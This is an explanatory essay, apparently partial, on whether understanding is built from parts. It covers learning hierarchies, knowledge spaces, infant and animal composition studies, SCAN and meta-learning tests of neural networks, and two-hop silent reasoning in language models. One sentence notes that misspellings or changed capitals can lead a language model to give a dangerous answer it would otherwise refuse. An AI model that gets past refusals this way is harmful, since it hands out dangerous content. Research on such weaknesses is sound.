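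In a very small hierarchy of skills, adding two-digit numbers depends on adding single digits and carrying. To work out 47 + 38, a pupil adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 1, 4 and 3 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A pupil who can add single digits but can't carry might write 715.

Only a pupil who has a higher skill without the lower skills it depends on counts against the hierarchy. Gagné tested seven ninth-grade boys, taught them the skills they lacked from the bottom up, and tested them again. The final task was to find formulas for the sums of number series, such as $n^2$ for the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers. The boys almost never had a higher skill without the ones beneath it.

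Seven boys is a small group, and the way researchers checked hierarchies also had a problem. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, built a hierarchy for whole-number addition and tested 111 children in grades 3 to 6. They also put the skills in a random order. The usual statistic, which measures how well passes and failures fit an order, supported both orders.

For example, suppose 100 children take tests of two unrelated skills. Eighty have both, ten have neither, five have only the first and five have only the second. Only five children contradict the claim that the second skill requires the first, and only five contradict the claim that the first requires the second, because most of the children have both skills.

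Gagné and Richard White nevertheless wrote in *Past and future research on learning hierarchies*, published the same year, that recent studies had almost settled the question in favour of hierarchies. The better evidence comes from several experiments from around 1970, in which students whose materials followed a hierarchy did better than students who got them in a scrambled order. So the order helps, but this doesn't show that it is necessary for everyone.

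Even good evidence for hierarchies would apply to only some kinds of understanding. Gagné (1984) separated intellectual skills, such as adding, from verbal information, such as facts, and thought that most findings about how people learn one kind don't carry over to the other. If he was right, experiments on arithmetic tell us little about how people come to understand the U.S. Civil War.

### Knowledge spaces

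A real curriculum has hundreds of skills, and pupils don't all learn them in the same order. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed knowledge space theory in the 1980s to describe what a pupil may know at any point. Their *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015) defines a pupil's knowledge state as the set of problem types the pupil has mastered.

Let $a$ be adding single digits, $c$ carrying and $t$ adding two-digit numbers. Three skills can form eight different sets. If $t$ requires both $a$ and $c$, nobody can be in the states $\{t\}$, $\{a, t\}$ or $\{c, t\}$. Five states are left:

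$$\varnothing, \quad \{a\}, \quad \{c\}, \quad \{a, c\}, \quad \{a, c, t\}$$

A pupil in state $\{a\}$ is ready to learn carrying but not two-digit addition. A pupil in state $\{a, c\}$ is ready for two-digit addition.

The theory also allows for alternative routes to the same skill. In an example with ten types of algebra problem, every student who can graph a line from its equation can also plot points, add integers, multiply a decimal by a whole number and find equivalent fractions. Each of these students can also either graph integer functions or both simplify quotients with exponents and multiply expressions like $(x + 2)(x + 3)$.

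Falmagne and his students used the theory to build ALEKS, an online tutoring system. It works out a student's state from 25 to 35 questions and then offers only problems the student should be ready to learn. In data from nearly two million attempts in elementary mathematics, students typically succeeded with 93% of these problems. This suggests that ALEKS chooses suitable next steps. It is weaker evidence that the prerequisites are necessary, because it doesn't show how often students would have succeeded with the problems ALEKS held back.

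### Prerequisites that are not parts

Doignon and Falmagne identify prerequisite skills by asking experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed one type of problem is practically certain to fail another. They then refine the answers with student data. A prerequisite in this sense is a skill whose absence predicts failure, and it need not be part of the later skill.

In the algebra example, every student who can add integers can also either multiply a decimal by a whole number or find equivalent fractions. But adding 5 and −3 doesn't involve multiplying decimals. Integers include negative numbers, which these students presumably studied after decimals and fractions, so a student who can't do either hasn't reached negative numbers yet.

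People may stop using an earlier skill after it has helped them learn a later one. Many children learn to add by counting on their fingers. Adults who know by heart that 7 + 5 = 12 may once have needed their fingers to learn this, but no longer do. In that case, the learning version of the hypothesis is true of their addition, but the constitution and processing versions are false.

A better test is to teach people the parts and then see whether they can manage a new combination without further teaching. Psychologists have tried this with babies, children and adults.

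### Two ducks

Pomiechowska, Bródy and colleagues (2024), in *Early-emerging combinatorial thought*, studied sixty 12-month-olds, who couldn't yet speak and understood only a handful of words. The researchers taught them two made-up words, "mize" for one thing and "padu" for two. According to Central European University's *Creativity starts in the cradle*, a hand pointed at a single car while a voice said "Look, mize car!", and at a pair of cars while the voice said "padu car".

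The babies then heard "padu duck", which was new to them, and saw one duck, two ducks, one ball and two balls. They looked more at the two ducks. In another version, one choice was a duck and a different object, such as a ball. A baby who checked separately for a duck and for two things could have chosen this pair, but the babies preferred the two ducks. They seem to have understood that "padu" referred to the number of ducks.

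This is good evidence that one-year-olds can combine concepts, since they can't have memorised a phrase they had never heard. But they had heard "padu" only in phrases such as "padu car", so they must have worked out its meaning from whole phrases, as someone might learn "four" from "Jupiter has four moons".

### Cars behind screens

Combining two changes seems to be harder than combining two words. Piantadosi and Aslin (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood*, showed 21 children, most of them about four years old, a car on a touchscreen. The car was red or blue and had dots or stars on it. When it drove behind a screen, its colour or pattern could change, and a picture on the screen showed how. After learning what each screen did, the children saw the car drive behind two screens in a row and chose its final appearance from four pictures. They got no feedback on their choices.

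If a red car with dots goes behind a blue screen and then a star screen, it should come out blue with stars. Children got problems like this right about half the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A child who applied only one screen's change would always have been wrong. The children did about as well on these problems as they had with single screens.

The children may have chosen the right car without imagining two changes in a row. A child could take the blue screen to mean "it will be blue" and the star screen to mean "it will have stars", and pick the only car that fits both. Piantadosi and Aslin accept that explanations of this kind are possible, but they are hard to reconcile with the results when both screens changed the same feature, for example from red to blue and back to red. A child who was confused only about the colour would still know the pattern and should be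 right half the time, but the children did no better than if they had picked a car at random.

Younger babies, at 9 months, did worse. In *Limits on composition of conceptual operations in 9-month-olds* (2018), Piantadosi, Palmeri and Aslin showed infants two kinds of change separately and then both together. The infants didn't seem to expect the combined result, although they could keep track of two changes that they didn't have to combine. By 15 months, according to *Function composition in human infants* by Pomiechowska, Téglás and Kovács, babies can combine a tool's two functions, which are turning an object into a different kind of object and duplicating it.

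The age at which children succeed at composition depends so much on the task that these studies can't establish when composition begins. In *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings*, nearly half of the kindergarteners and first graders tested could continue patterns such as a wavy line with growing waves, which combines repetition with growth. The same paper mentions a task with two successive changes that only children of seven and a half or older could do. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* (2025) suggests that young infants may fail composition tasks because they have trouble calling their concepts to mind, since they can succeed when someone points at an object or shows them a picture of it.

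### Practising one feature at a time

In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) taught adults to drag a pirate to a hidden location that depended on a coloured shape. There were five colours and five shapes, making 25 cues. In the grid version, one feature fixed the column and the other the row. If red meant the left column and a crab meant the top row, a red crab meant the top left corner. In a circular version, one feature fixed the distance from the centre and the other the direction. Nobody explained these rules to the participants.

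Everybody practised on nine cues with feedback and then had to place the other sixteen without it. In the first experiment, some people practised on every shape in one colour and every colour in one shape, so that only one feature changed at a time. For others, colour and shape always changed together. In the second experiment everyone practised on cues of the first kind, but some people finished with one feature before starting on the other and some saw the cues in a mixed order. The table gives the share of people who did better than guessing on the new cues in the second half of the experiment:

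| Practice | Grid | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| One feature changes at a time | about 74% | 84% |
| Both features change together | 34% | 70% |
| One feature, then the other | 81% | 92% |
| The same kind of cues in mixed order | 60% | 80% |

The differences for the circle are borderline, though a finer measure of people's accuracy confirmed them. These figures leave out 127 of the 605 participants, who hadn't learned the practice cues well enough. Of the rest, 72% could handle new combinations, compared with 11% of the standard neural networks that Dekker and colleagues trained on the same cues.

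Practising in a way that separates the parts helps, but people didn't necessarily learn one part before the other. Someone who knew only the rule for colours would put red cues in the correct column but often in the wrong row. Dekker and colleagues found signs of such a stage in 38% of people. More people seemed to go straight from guessing to using both rules. People also improved as quickly on the new cues as on the practised ones, which suggests that they didn't have to learn separately how to combine the rules.

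Learning better from a good order isn't enough to show that people are combining parts. *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (2025) reports that people learned a single visual task more easily when it gradually got harder, and there were no separate tasks to combine. The pirate game gives stronger evidence of combining because people succeeded with combinations they hadn't practised.

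### What monkeys' brains reuse

If a later skill really contains an earlier one, we might expect the brain to do the same thing when using either. Tafazoli and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for this in monkeys that had learned three tasks. In each of them, the monkey saw a coloured shape and answered by looking towards a corner of the screen:

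- In the shape task, it looked to the upper left if the shape was more like a bunny and to the lower right if it was more like a letter T.
- In one colour task, it looked to the upper right for red and the lower left for green.
- In the other colour task, it looked to the lower right for red and the upper left for green.

The last of these tasks combines the judgement from the other colour task with the responses from the shape task. The monkeys' brains represented colour with the same patterns of activity in both colour tasks, and represented the response with the same patterns in the two tasks that used the same corners. As a monkey performed a task, its brain turned the pattern for the feature it had to judge into the pattern for its response. Tafazoli and colleagues conclude that the brain can carry out several tasks by combining shared components.

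This shows that the component is still in use, which a learning order can't show. But the monkeys had learned all three tasks, so the recordings don't show that knowing two of them was enough for the third. Work on drawing comes closer to this. The Transmitter's *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems* describes monkeys that learned to draw simple symbols and later had to draw complex shapes made of them. While they drew the complex shapes, patterns of activity from the simple symbols recurred in the ventral premotor cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning movements. This is a good example of parts surviving in the whole, though drawing a shape made of symbols is very different from understanding a sentence.

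### When the whole changes the parts

Learning a more complex idea can change the simpler understanding it builds on. A child who first learns to multiply whole numbers may think of 3 × 8 as 8 + 8 + 8, and may conclude that multiplying makes numbers bigger. Neither idea works for 0.5 × 8, which is 4. To understand multiplication in general, the child has to think of it as scaling, so that multiplying by 3 stretches a length to three times its size and multiplying by 0.5 shrinks it to half. The child can then think of 3 × 8 as scaling too, but a test of whole-number multiplication wouldn't show this change because the answer is still 24.

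The picture of the growing square can do something similar for odd numbers. A student who knew 7 only as a number that doesn't divide evenly by 2 can then also see it as the layer that turns a 3 by 3 square into a 4 by 4 one.

In a knowledge space, a student who learns something new keeps the old skills and adds another. This helps in deciding what to teach next, but it leaves out changes in how the student understands the old skills. Such changes also make the constitution version harder to test by looking at what people learned first. If understanding multiplication in general partly consists of understanding 3 × 8, the relevant understanding of 3 × 8 may be a later one, not the one the child started with.

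An experiment with monkeys suggests that the order of learning can affect whether complex understanding is built from simpler understanding. Two pairs of monkeys had to sort directions of movement into categories. One pair had first learned to tell individual directions apart, while the other learned only the categories. According to *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history*, brain activity in the pair that learned only the categories was more strongly organised around them, even in its responses to individual directions. In the other pair, activity still reflected the directions themselves after the monkeys had learned the categories. Both pairs were doing the same task, but there were only four monkeys, and a difference in brain activity isn't necessarily a difference in understanding.

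## Tests of whether neural networks recombine what they have learned

In the pirate game, most people could place combinations of colour and shape that they had never practised, but few neural networks trained on the same cues could. Researchers have run such tests since Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks give no reason to expect thought to be systematic. The tests measure compositional generalization, which is success on new combinations of items or rules that the network learned separately or in other combinations.

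### The word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a widely used test called SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and has to write out the matching list of actions. SCAN has 13 words, which make 20,910 commands. One of them is "jump opposite left and walk thrice":

1. "Jump" stands for the action JUMP.
2. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, so "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.
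3. "Thrice" repeats an action three times, so "walk thrice" becomes WALK WALK WALK.
4. "And" puts the first part before the second. The answer is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

With "after" in place of "and", the walking would come first.

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then write the actions one at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands gave about 93% accuracy.

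Lake and Baroni then trained networks on commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while walking, running and looking appeared in every kind of command. In the test, the networks had to carry out commands like "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, and the best one got 1.2% of these commands right.

When they held back "turn left" instead, the best network got 90% right, probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it next to other actions. JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". The networks seem to have learned which actions go with which words in which contexts, rather than a rule for "twice" that works for any action.

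Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left", though it is hard to imagine a person understanding only the first.

The failure on "jump" is easier to excuse. A person knows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, but the network's training gave no evidence of this, as Lake and Baroni acknowledged. They added some combined commands with "jump" to the training. With eight of these added, the best network got 38% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88%. So the network could learn to use the word, but it needed many examples where Lake and Baroni suspected that a person would need none, though they didn't test any people.

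According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up study tested whether networks could combine familiar words in an unfamiliar way, as in "jump around right", and again found that they didn't learn compositionally. Convolutional networks, another type, did better, but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

### Practising on invented languages

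Six years after the first test, its inventors announced that a network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a small transformer, the type of network on which today's language models are based. They added no special machinery for handling symbols and changed only what the network practised. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, and it works like this:

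1. A program invents a small language. Four of its words each stand for a coloured circle. Three others are function words, which repeat or rearrange the circles that neighbouring words stand for.
2. The program writes 14 study examples in this language, each with its answer, and 10 new queries.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as one long string and produces an answer. Training adjusts the network to make the right answer more likely.
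4. The program repeats this with a new language, in which the same words mean different things. There are 100,000 languages in all.
5. For the final test, the researchers stop adjusting the network and give it a language it has never met.

Memorising word meanings is useless here, because they change with every language. To do well, the network has to learn each language's meanings from the study examples and then combine them.

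Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same final test. In one version of its language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Blicket" puts the circle for the word before it on both sides of the circle for the word after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green. Nobody explained these rules, but the study examples stayed on the screen. The table compares people's answers with answers drawn at random from those the network considered likely:

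| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| New queries answered correctly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the circles in the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

When the network gave only its single best answer, the most successful of ten training runs got every query right. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got none right.

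The network's human-like errors are less impressive than they look, because Lake and Baroni put them into the training. For one training query in five, they replaced the correct answer with the kind of error people make, choosing that proportion to match people's accuracy. A program that applied the correct rules but sometimes made the same kinds of error predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

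The network did better than such a program on a second task, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of made-up phrases without seeing any examples. Most people gave each word one circle and put the circles in the same order as the words. After training on other participants' guesses, the network reproduced this pattern and some of the less regular answers.

Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN, where their method cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99% to 0.2%. The network still got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than any in training. It also failed on new sentence structures in COGS, a test that involves translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new language falls within the range of those the network has practised on, but doesn't by itself enable a network to generalize beyond it.

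### Small changes to the test

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found failures both inside and outside that range. They used the version of the network trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the study examples from the human experiment and generated 100 other queries at random, testing each with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 queries right for every pairing, 24 for only some pairings, and 25 for none.

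One query the network often got wrong had the form "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", with English words replacing the made-up ones. "Yellow thrice" is three yellow circles, and "red surround yellow" is red, yellow, red. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. The study examples show "yellow" only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. The network could answer "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", but it often failed when the first word was changed to "red". It was right 62% of the time when the colour shown only by itself was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow, though the colours are only labels and should make no difference. Shuffling the study examples, which Lake suggested, raised the scores but didn't remove the differences.

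Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "thrice" so that it repeated a circle some other number of times. In the practice languages, function words always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to produce any number of circles in that range, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It couldn't learn to produce one circle or nine. Outside the range, it failed even when the query was one of the study examples and it only had to copy the answer. They also trained new networks on languages in which no function word produced four circles. These networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat a circle four times, although they had practised on both smaller and larger numbers.

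The networks may fail at nine circles because they learned a maximum length in training. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found that networks trained in this way almost always stop after the eighth circle, even when the first eight are correct. No answer in training was longer than eight circles.

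That doesn't explain the failure to repeat a circle once. In the practice languages, a colour word always stood for exactly one circle, while a function word always produced at least two. The networks seem to have learned this pattern too. In one test by Willkomm and colleagues, the study examples implied that "dax" stood for two circles, blue and yellow. The networks reproduced every study example correctly but answered the query "dax" with a single circle.

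These networks may simply have learned, from 100,000 languages, what languages are like. People also bring expectations to a new language, but a person who had just seen "dax" contribute two circles to several phrases would presumably give up an expectation that conflicted with this.

The failures inside the practised range are more damaging, since Lake and Baroni's own condition doesn't account for them. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 new languages used to check the network during training. In 179 of them, only the pairing of words with meanings was new, and the network had already practised the combination of function rules. A high score on these languages therefore mostly shows that the network can apply familiar rules when words are given new meanings.

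In the language where the network did worst, it treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only study example with "twice" had the form "red thrice twice", and its answer was six red circles. If "twice" also meant tripling, the answer would have been nine circles. A careful reader could work this out, especially since other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear. Woydt and colleagues attribute the error partly to the network having to answer in one go, without checking a guess about the rules against the examples.

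The most revealing test by Willkomm and colleagues used two function words that were both well within the practised range. We can call them "after", which swaps its two sides, and "then", which keeps them in order. The study examples showed each word alone and both of them together. Consider the query "red after green then blue after yellow":

1. "Green then blue" is green, blue.
2. "After" comes on both sides of this phrase, so what stands to its right moves to the front and what stands to its left moves to the end.
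3. The answer is yellow, green, blue, red.

The network got every query of this kind wrong. About 80% of its answers would have been correct if all three function words had been "after", which here would give yellow, blue, green, red. Yet it answered queries with three "afters" perfectly. Willkomm and colleagues also tested the parts separately, using one query with only the inner part of the longer expression and another with the whole expression and the correct answer to the inner part already filled in. The network got both right in about 99% of cases. A version trained without deliberate errors did the same.

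### How large the gap with people is

Lake also co-wrote a more optimistic survey, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths et al., 2025). He and his colleagues accept that networks still compose less reliably than people, but think the gap "is smaller than ever before". Their main evidence comes from large language models, which can, for example, prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. That combination is unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

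They also argue that people are a less demanding standard than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, people got a fifth of the answers wrong, often by following simple habits instead of the rules. Both people and language models are worse at judging logical arguments when the conclusions conflict with what they know about the world. A network that shares people's weaknesses may therefore predict their behavior better than a program that always follows the rules.

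Much of the survey's evidence for language models is anecdotal, as the survey acknowledges, and some of it is unfavourable. It mentions that a misspelling or a change of capital letters can lead a language model to give a dangerous answer it would otherwise refuse. We wouldn't expect this of a mind that understands a request through its words. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that GPT-4 got only 58% on the coloured-circles task in Lake and Baroni's own trial. That was in 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

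The negative results from the invented languages are also hard to extend to language models. Lake and Baroni's network has about 1.4 million adjustable numbers and was trained only on puzzles about coloured circles. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that large models have a similar weakness, hidden by the size and variety of their training data, but their experiments don't test this.

Goodale and Mascarenhas return to the old objection that a neural network can be systematic, but that this doesn't explain why people always are. Suppose a language has only four sentences, "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". A mind could store them as a list. But if everyone who speaks the language understands all four, the list doesn't explain why nobody understands just three, whereas an analysis into two names and a verb does. On this view, even a perfect score on every test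 would leave open why people are always systematic, unless someone could say why the training was bound to produce that score.

Griffiths and colleagues would explain why networks become more systematic with practice by looking at the problem a network has to solve. Language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and a network trained on them has to approximate those systems to do well. So we can explain what networks and people do in terms of symbols even if the mechanism contains none, just as aerodynamics explains flight without describing feathers. This account seems reasonable, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that Goodale and Mascarenhas want. The query with "after" and "then" shows that practice on each rule separately doesn't always enable a network to combine them.

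### What follows from passing or failing

A network that passes one of these tests can recombine forms and rules of the kind the test contains, but some tests require more recombining than others. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), Vegner, de Souza and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley devised in 1994. At the weakest level, a learner can handle new sentences if each word is in a position where the learner has met it before. At the strongest level, which Hadley thought closest to people, it can also handle words in positions that are new for them. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random version of SCAN, on which networks got 99.8%, requires only the weakest level. The "jump" version aims at the strongest, but even there, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a network doesn't necessarily need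 strong generalization to do well on SCAN.

Animal research has had the same difficulty. Psychologists used to test whether animals understand sameness by showing them a pair of matching shapes and letting them choose between another matching pair and a mismatched one. Some animals turned out to be responding to how varied each set of shapes was, which doesn't require understanding a relation between two things.

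If a network passes a well-designed test by writing JUMP JUMP in answer to "jump twice", this shows that it can apply "twice" to "jump", but not that it has any idea of jumping. Such tests measure what Nefdt calls outcome compositionality, and to find out whether the network really combines the parts, we have to look inside it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this with seven language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, and found that a formula pairing each word with its position could largely replace the models' internal representations.

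Failing a test doesn't prove that the structure is missing, either. Vegner and colleagues compare a network with a young child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to look for it. A network might represent the parts of a sentence correctly and lose track of them at a later stage. On the COGS test, for example, the same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures when researchers rewrote the logical formulas without changing their meaning, so some of the earlier failures were due to notation.

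A network's failure counts against its understanding only if people who understand would avoid it. In Lake and Baroni's human experiment, participants got about one query in five wrong, even after the researchers excluded five of the 30 recruits for missing attention checks and dropped answers from stages where a participant hadn't learned the study examples. We wouldn't conclude that someone who slipped up on a long phrase didn't understand "three times".

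Some of the networks' failures would be very surprising in a person. Someone who can follow "jump right and turn left twice" can follow "jump right and turn left". Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people who had practised repeating things three and five times to have no trouble repeating them four times, and they are almost certainly right. But neither they nor Willkomm and colleagues gave their new tests to people.

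This matters most for queries like "red after green then blue after yellow". A person in a hurry might treat the "then" as another "after", much as some listeners take "the dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man. With time and a pencil, most people would probably get these queries right, since they could work out one part at a time and write it down. The network had to answer each query in one go. A fair comparison would test people both under time pressure and at leisure. If people in a hurry made the same mistakes, the network's failure would look like a limit on its processing, like that of a reader who knows every word of "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" but can't make sense of it. If they didn't, the failure would be much better evidence that the network hadn't grasped what "then" and "after" do.

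## Language models that have the parts and miss the whole

Large language models are trained on far more text than the networks in the coloured-circle experiments, and they learn many facts from it. To test whether a model can combine these facts, researchers ask two-hop questions, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Answering one requires two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second.

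1. Tesla died at the age of 86.
2. The element with atomic number 86 is radon.

The number 86 connects the two facts but doesn't appear in the question. A model might correctly answer "How old was Tesla when he died?" and "Which element has atomic number 86?" and still get the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those whose component questions it answers correctly. If a model knows both facts for 200 combined questions and answers 120 of them correctly, its gap is 40%.

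Ofir Press and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, report that the gap Press found persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters, so building bigger models didn't seem to close it. The gap narrows when a model writes out its steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. Much of the later research therefore concerns silent answers, which a model gives without writing any steps.

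A wrong answer doesn't show that the model misunderstood the question, since a person can understand every word of the question about Tesla without knowing how old he was. The gap has more to do with understanding a subject matter, because the model has the facts but doesn't connect them, like the student who had learned each cause separately and still couldn't say why the shop sign fell.

### Facts learned separately

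A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without combining facts. Many web pages give the year in which Barack Obama's wife was born, so a model may remember it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by further training existing models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on invented facts. The models answered two-hop questions about these facts when they could write out their steps. Without those steps, they could combine two facts that had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but they failed completely if they had learned the facts separately.

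Karmim and colleagues trained small models, with 124 to 774 million parameters, from scratch so that they could control everything the models read. They invented 100,000 people, gave each one attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and assigned each one a friend and an enemy. Questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" therefore required combining two facts. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of two-hop questions when they had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

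Adding combined facts to the training text helped only with questions about the people in those facts. With the best mixture of formats, the smallest model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in combined facts. Its accuracy stayed at 1% for everyone else, although it had learned the single facts about them. Accuracy on questions that joined three facts stayed at 1% or 2% for both groups. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

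The wording of the combined facts also mattered. When they always named the friend, as in "Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, who was born in May", the model practiced writing out the middle step but still got only 2% of the silent questions right. When they left the name out, it got 54% right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, narrowed down the cause using a model with eight layers and facts made of abstract symbols. They taught it every fact individually but let only some of the facts appear in combinations. The model could later answer new silent questions if the *second* fact in the chain had appeared in some combination, whether or not the first one had. When the second fact had only ever appeared alone, the model never learned to use it in a chain, however long the training lasted. This seems to be because the model looks up single facts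 in its early layers but needs the second fact in its later ones. When the team made the model run the same layers twice, it succeeded on all the types of question.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model has to meet a person in combinations before it can answer silent two-hop questions about them. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that this is too strong, at least for abstract symbols. They also used an eight-layer model and kept 5% of the facts out of all combinations. They then presented every single fact in a second format as well, with a meaningless placeholder that moved the fact to the position the second fact has in a two-hop question. The model eventually joined the held-out facts without error, although it had never seen any of them in a combination. Three conditions were necessary:

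- The held-out facts had to appear in the new format.
- The other facts had to appear in it too.
- The model had to practise combinations of those other facts.

These results make it doubtful that the failing models had both parts. They could give Thierry's birthday when the question named him, but not when they had to work out for themselves that it was about him. This would be very strange in a person. A defender of the constitution version can fairly say that such a model hasn't fully grasped the second fact, so this isn't a case of understanding the parts without the whole. This reply has some content, because the defender can specify what the model lacks, which is the ability to use a fact when it has to identify the subject itself.

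### Silent answers from larger models

Facts in the prompt ought to be easier to join than facts in memory. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters that he had trained from scratch on one to two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each prompt gave the birth years of three people and matched each of three others to one of them. For example, a prompt might give Ann's birth year and say that Bob was born in the same year. The model then had to fill in Bob's year.

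Almost all the models did about as well as guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. Yet without the unrelated text, every model found a birth year stated directly in the prompt at least 99% of the time. All of these models had been trained only to continue text, not to answer questions.

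The leading commercial models do much better, but it is hard to rule out that they remember an answer, because their makers don't disclose the models' size or training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test that leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models still joined the facts without writing out the intermediate step 80% of the time when the connecting item was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

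Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions like the one about Tesla. He chose facts that models should already know from their ordinary training and kept the connecting items hard to guess. Around the start of 2026 the silent scores were:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

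No model did much better than chance with four facts. A model may get some questions wrong because it doesn't know one of the facts, so a score of 60% doesn't mean a gap of exactly 40%. Greenblatt had no direct way to turn off Gemini's written reasoning, so he counted any answer that included it as wrong. He says there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

To get the scores for Opus and Gemini, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the question, but processing them gives the model more room to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on questions that combine two facts. On three facts it scored 18%, about half its score with the numbers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The model had the same knowledge either way, so many of its failures were failures to use what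 it knew. Similarly, a reader can know every word of "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" and still need more time to understand it.

Newer models can join longer chains. On a lookup test, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra silently followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Chains of remembered facts are harder. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in a certain inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city, and Subramani identified the city in increasingly roundabout ways:

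| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the fall from 62% to 20% probably comes from the length of the chain, not a gap in Astra's knowledge. Subramani calls his study unsystematic. It used 24 prompts, with 20 or 50 attempts at each, and he picked out the most instructive ones. But he made up many of the questions himself, so Astra probably had not seen the answers.

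He suspects that Astra does well because it reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, as Zhang and Wang's small model did. Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each word, but so does making a model bigger. Whatever the cause, the gap Press measured isn't a fixed limit on what these models can do silently, though their silent answers still become less reliable with each added fact.

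### Skills that work alone

Facts aren't the only parts a model might fail to combine. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught skills separately to models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They left the models themselves unchanged and trained a short block of numbers for each skill, which makes the model carry out one operation when someone places it before the input. One pair of skills works like this:

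1. The first skill moves the leading digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782.
2. The second swaps neighbouring digits in pairs, so 66473782 becomes 66747328.

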